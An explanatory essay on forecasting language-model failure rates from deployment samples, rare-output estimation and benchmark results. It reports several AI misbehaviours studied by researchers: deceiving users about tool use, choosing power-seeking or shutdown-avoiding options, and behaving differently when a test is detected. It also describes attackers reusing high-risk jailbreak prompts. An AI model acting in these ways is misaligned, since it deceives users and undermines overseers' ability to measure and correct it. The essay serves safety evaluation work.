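Log-loss may be more useful for watching a single deployment over time. If the hospital keeps the same reference model and the average rises from 3.0 to 3.6 bits per token in a week, the patients or their messages have probably changed, and an engineer should read a sample. The size of the rise doesn't measure danger, though, because a switch from English to Portuguese could raise the average more than a switch from questions about headaches to questions about overdoses.

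## Predicting a language model's failure rate from samples of its use

A developer can estimate how often a language model fails from a random sample of conversations, without first measuring its input space. By the zero-failure bound, 30,000 random conversations without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, whatever the conversations are about. But the sample has to resemble the conversations people will have with the model after release, and a new model has no such conversations to sample. The most popular models also answer billions of prompts a day, so a failure far too rare to show up in testing could still happen daily.

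### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Before release, a new model has no conversations with users to sample, but developers can use conversations with the previous model instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes random ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another language model, the grader, labels the replies that contain a particular kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it labels is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in that way. After release, the same grader counts that misbehaviour in real use.

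The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze their forecasts before looking at the real figures. This made the test blind, but not quite a prediction before release, because the forecasts include a change they made to the method after GPT-5.4 came out.

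Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, though much of this may be because common misbehaviours stay common from one model to the next. A harder test compares the replay with a forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on average (p = 0.66). It did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer in 8 of those 11 cases.

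The replay also predicted changes better than one of OpenAI's existing tests, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate had changed by at least that factor and both methods gave a forecast, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 and the existing test in 7. Prompts chosen to find faults are a poor guide to the failure rate, as the theory of the operational profile would suggest.

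The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find out why, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that any remaining error had to come from differences between the replay software and the real service. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. How faithfully the replay imitated the service therefore mattered more than the difference between old and new conversations, which is the part that a better description of the input space could help with.

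Agents are harder to replay because their later inputs depend on what they do. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could damage them, so Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex. A judge model saw the real ending of a session beside a simulated one and had to pick out the real one. At first it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. That is encouraging for coding, where a computer can store the whole state of a project, but a negotiation with another company's agent would be harder to reconstruct.

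Outsiders have no access to ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, argue that governments and independent researchers need some way to evaluate models under realistic conditions. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of cases, where guessing would get 50%. The result is better than one might expect, given that the WildChat conversations in this test date from 2023 and 2024 and were with much older models.

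A replay of n conversations reveals little about failures that occur less often than once in n conversations. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. In a service with a billion conversations a day, that failure would occur about 100 times a day.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test normally records only whether the model failed. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that is refused once could get dangerous instructions on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each prompt by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer contains the unwanted content. Two prompts that were both refused in testing may have elicitation probabilities of one in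 a thousand and one in a billion, and the first should concern the developer more.

The forecast uses only the prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

score = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that, for the riskiest prompts, the score has a straight-line relationship with the logarithm of the number of prompts:

ln(1/n) = a × score + b

Here the score is the one that only 1 prompt in n exceeds. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extends the line to larger n. The assumption that the line is straight comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, and the straight line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

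The formula means that the exponent of the probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size. Another tenfold increase takes it to 2.67, and one more takes it to 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, compared with about 0.01% for the riskiest of 1,000.

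The developer can then work out the chance of at least one bad answer when each prompt gets a single reply:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The probability of at least one bad answer across many prompts can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce one. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a bad answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%.

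To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts, which they checked against sets of up to 90,000. They tested two Claude models and the base versions of both, which had not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They compared the results with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

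| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad answer (from 1,000 prompts) | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The 50-fold error is an average over very uneven forecasts. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 or so on average. Larger samples helped. With 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The line also underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so the line is the safer method.

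Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because calculating that takes a single run of the model. The same instructions worded differently would not count. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticises this shortcut and develops a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer to a prompt with less computation. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller check, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looking for a telltale keyword. The typical error in that check was only 1.5-fold.

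They also forecast whether a model would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, under different standing instructions from a business. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The advantage was smaller in the cases a developer would care about most, where nothing in the sample had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option. In those cases the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve.

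The method requires no list of cells or entropy figure, but the sample must include the start of the tail. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is in a language in which the model's safeguards hardly work, and half the answers to those prompts are harmful. A sample of 900 prompts has a 91% chance of containing none of them, and a line fitted to the other prompts would not reveal them. A sample of 90,000 would contain about nine. Variety matters because a service with many small and unusual groups of users has more places where such a weakness could go unnoticed, but a group this rare would hardly change an entropy figure.

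### Estimating the probability of one rare output

Jones and colleagues built on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center. Wu and Hilton removed the randomness from the model's answers, so that a given input always produces the same next token. They then tried to estimate the share of inputs that produce a particular token, when that share is too small to find by random sampling. This share is Pai's failure probability if producing the chosen token counts as a wrong answer.

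The experiments used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial kinds of input, such as strings of random English words. Each model was run on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs and had to predict probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

*Importance sampling* tests inputs that are likely to produce the rare output more often than they occur in reality, then gives them less weight in the estimate to correct for this. Suppose the output appears whenever the input contains a certain word, and only then, and the word has a probability of one in a million. The engineer can put the word into half the test inputs. Those inputs are then 500,000 times as common in the test as in reality, so the engineer divides their weight by 500,000 and gets the correct estimate of one in a million.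 This method did best in the experiments, but calculating the weights requires knowing how probable each input is in reality. Wu and Hilton knew this because they had invented the inputs, but nobody knows it for the prompts that people send to a chatbot.

*Activation extrapolation* estimates the probability of the rare output without searching for such inputs. One version splits the network's internal response to each input into two parts and recombines the parts from different inputs, so the 65,536 responses yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. This requires only a sample of inputs, but it assumes the two parts vary independently, which may not be true.

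Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both the estimation methods and the scoring. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced the output and returned an estimate of zero. Because their score is undefined at zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted all the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu devised a score that handles zeros and lets the user decide how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate.

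They also tried a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁹ is the product of nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten. When the score penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, this method did better than the recombination method on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, the recombination method could do better, because its errors tended to be overestimates. That bias may be welcome in assurance, since an underestimate could put an unsafe component into service, whereas an overestimate leads to unnecessary testing.

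None of this work shows that such estimates are accurate for a full-sized model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the straight-line method of Jones and colleagues to agents, and trains the agents so that their worst cases become easier to forecast.

### Improbable tasks and improbable answers

These methods estimate how often a model fails, but they don't explain which prompts it fails on. If it failed on the improbable ones, there would be some reason to link entropy to failure, because entropy is the average improbability of the inputs.

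McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, looked for effects of probability in tasks where it should not matter. They reasoned that a language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of text from the internet, so it should do better when the text involved is common there. They tested five models on 11 tasks. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

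| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable | Accuracy, less probable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decode a simple cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | How common the version of the game is | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a sentence in a simple cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

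The cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 12 and 13 are equally hard to undo, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the internet. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but from a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, includes an example in which GPT-4 answers "30" both when there are 30 letters to count and when there are 29. The number 30 is much more common than 29 in ordinary text.

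The probability of the input mattered less than the probability of the answer. An engineer who bases the grade on input entropy would therefore be measuring the weaker influence. The engineer can't easily use the answer's probability instead, because that requires knowing the right answer.

The effect may also be smaller in ordinary use than in these tests. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks they expected to be difficult for a next-word predictor, and some of the improbable answers are jumbles of words that few users would want.

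Since then, developers have trained models to work through a problem before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind. o1 did much better overall than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The difference in accuracy between common and rare versions of a task mostly disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the letter i into reverse alphabetical order.

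On some tasks, o1 was about as accurate on the rare version as on the common one but used more tokens. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters. So an improbable task can be harder for a model without causing more errors, if the model has enough spare capacity. Models have improved a great deal since o1, and these percentages don't show how accurate newer models are.

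Later work gives mixed evidence on how well probability predicts errors. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) tried to predict a model's mistakes before it answered, using only the probability the model gave each input token. This worked better than standard methods on five datasets of idioms and other difficult language. For larger models, the most useful signal came from particular stretches of the text rather than from the whole input. Averaging over the input would blur this signal, and averaging over all inputs would blur it further.

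Other studies found failures that are not visible in perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that a model that becomes very confident on one input must get some other inputs wrong without any visible effect on perplexity. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that a constraint on how to answer can make a model's answers much less thorough. The researchers suspected that the constraint might force the model to write improbable text, but perplexity did not explain the failure. They attribute it to poor planning, which models acquire when they are trained to follow instructions.

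### Questions that look easy

An assessor without any probabilities might judge a task by its appearance and demand less evidence if a child could do it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on such tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in families of four close variants.

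The five best models gave the right answer on 96–98% of single tries. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. Each model could solve every family at least some of the time, so the lower score was not due to a lack of ability.

Much of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time. The failure rate comes from the single-try score, so the lower score doesn't mean that the models fail on 14% of easy questions. Even a single-try score of 98% means a failure rate of 2%, which is 200 times the target of 1 in 10,000. The lower score matters when a job consists of many easy steps, or when someone has watched a model succeed once and concludes that it will always succeed.

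But neither score estimates how often models fail on easy questions in real use. Each family's original question entered the exam only if at least one of five models failed it in four tries and reviewers found the failure absurd. Easy questions that every model answers reliably were left out on purpose. The exam is therefore good evidence that models can be unreliable on tasks that look trivial, but it cannot be used to estimate how common such tasks are.

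*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap with 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, and the best of six leading models scored 10.6%. A model still scored 2.4% without the pictures, so some of that 10.6% did not require seeing them.

These results are a problem for schemes that let assessors rate input complexity by category. People judge complexity by how hard a task is for them, and a picture of mugs seems simple because they can interpret it without effort. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and that extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text. An entropy calculated from the pixels would avoid this human bias, but it could not explain the differences between models either, because all the models answered the same questions. The consistency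 scores of 12 of them ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

### The probability of one prompt and the entropy of them all

Under one condition, the entropy of the prompts would predict the failure rate exactly. Suppose every bit of improbability added the same amount to a prompt's chance of failure:

chance of failure = c × log₂(1/p)

Averaging both sides over all prompts gives a failure rate equal to c times the entropy, so doubling the entropy would double the failure rate.

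There is little reason to expect such a straight line. Suppose a model fails only on prompts with more than 100 bits of improbability. In one deployment, every prompt has 20 bits. In another, 90% of prompts have 10 bits and the rest have 110. Both deployments have an entropy of 20 bits, but the model never fails in the first and fails on 10% of prompts in the second. An engineer who looked at the prompts one by one would see the difference.

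Another difference is that entropy depends on how often a prompt occurs in a particular deployment, while McCoy and colleagues were concerned with how common a text is on the internet. If a company sends a model the same message in a shift-12 cipher all day, the entropy is zero, but the model could still get it wrong every time. Log-loss from a reference model is closer to what McCoy and colleagues measured, and a developer can calculate it for each prompt. To turn it into a failure rate, the developer would have to grade a sample of answers at each level of log-loss, but grading a plain random sample would give the failure rate directly.

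### Changed use, attackers, tests and graders

All these forecasts depend on future prompts resembling the sample. The sample in OpenAI's replay remained largely representative from one GPT-5 model to the next, but those models had similar uses. When a model gains a new tool, old conversations contain no requests for it. Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more from week to week while a single model was in service than between successive models. Changes to the service may have caused some of this variation. Either way, a forecast from one month may not hold for the next, even if the model stays the same.

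Attackers change the prompts deliberately. Jones and colleagues assumed attackers who do not learn from their attempts, and note that real ones may adapt. In the worked example, the riskiest of 100,000 prompts had an elicitation probability of 1.7%. Even without adapting, someone who sent that prompt 200 times would very probably get a harmful answer. If that person then published the prompt and its share of all traffic rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, it would produce harmful answers 100 times as often. A forecast of the riskiest prompt's elicitation probability is more useful against attackers than an average failure rate, because it estimates what a determined person could find. But the forecast doesn't cover new kinds of prompt that attackers invent, because it is based only on the kinds in the sample.

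A model might also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use. It classified 99–100% of conventional tests as tests, along with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how its work would be checked in 0.8% to 76% of conventional tests, depending on the type, but in only about 0.1% of real or replayed conversations. These results are the strongest argument for replaying real traffic, but they do not show that a more capable model could not spot a replay, particularly one with simulated tools.

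Finally, the graders make mistakes, and when failures are rare, even a good grader's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose a misbehaviour occurs in 1 of every 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000. It will then flag about 101 replies in 100,000, of which at most one is a real case. Checking the forecast after release with the same grader does not solve this. If the true rate tripled, the count would rise only from 101 to 103, so the forecast would still appear very accurate.

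Some misbehaviour, such as deception, may be visible only in the model's reasoning. OpenAI's graders can read this reasoning, but outsiders usually can't. In the WildChat test, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for such misbehaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. The method would lose more accuracy if future models reasoned in ways that people and graders could not follow.

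Questions with an agreed answer are easier to grade, but the agreed answer can be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 of the official answers were wrong or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 questions correctly would score about 84%.
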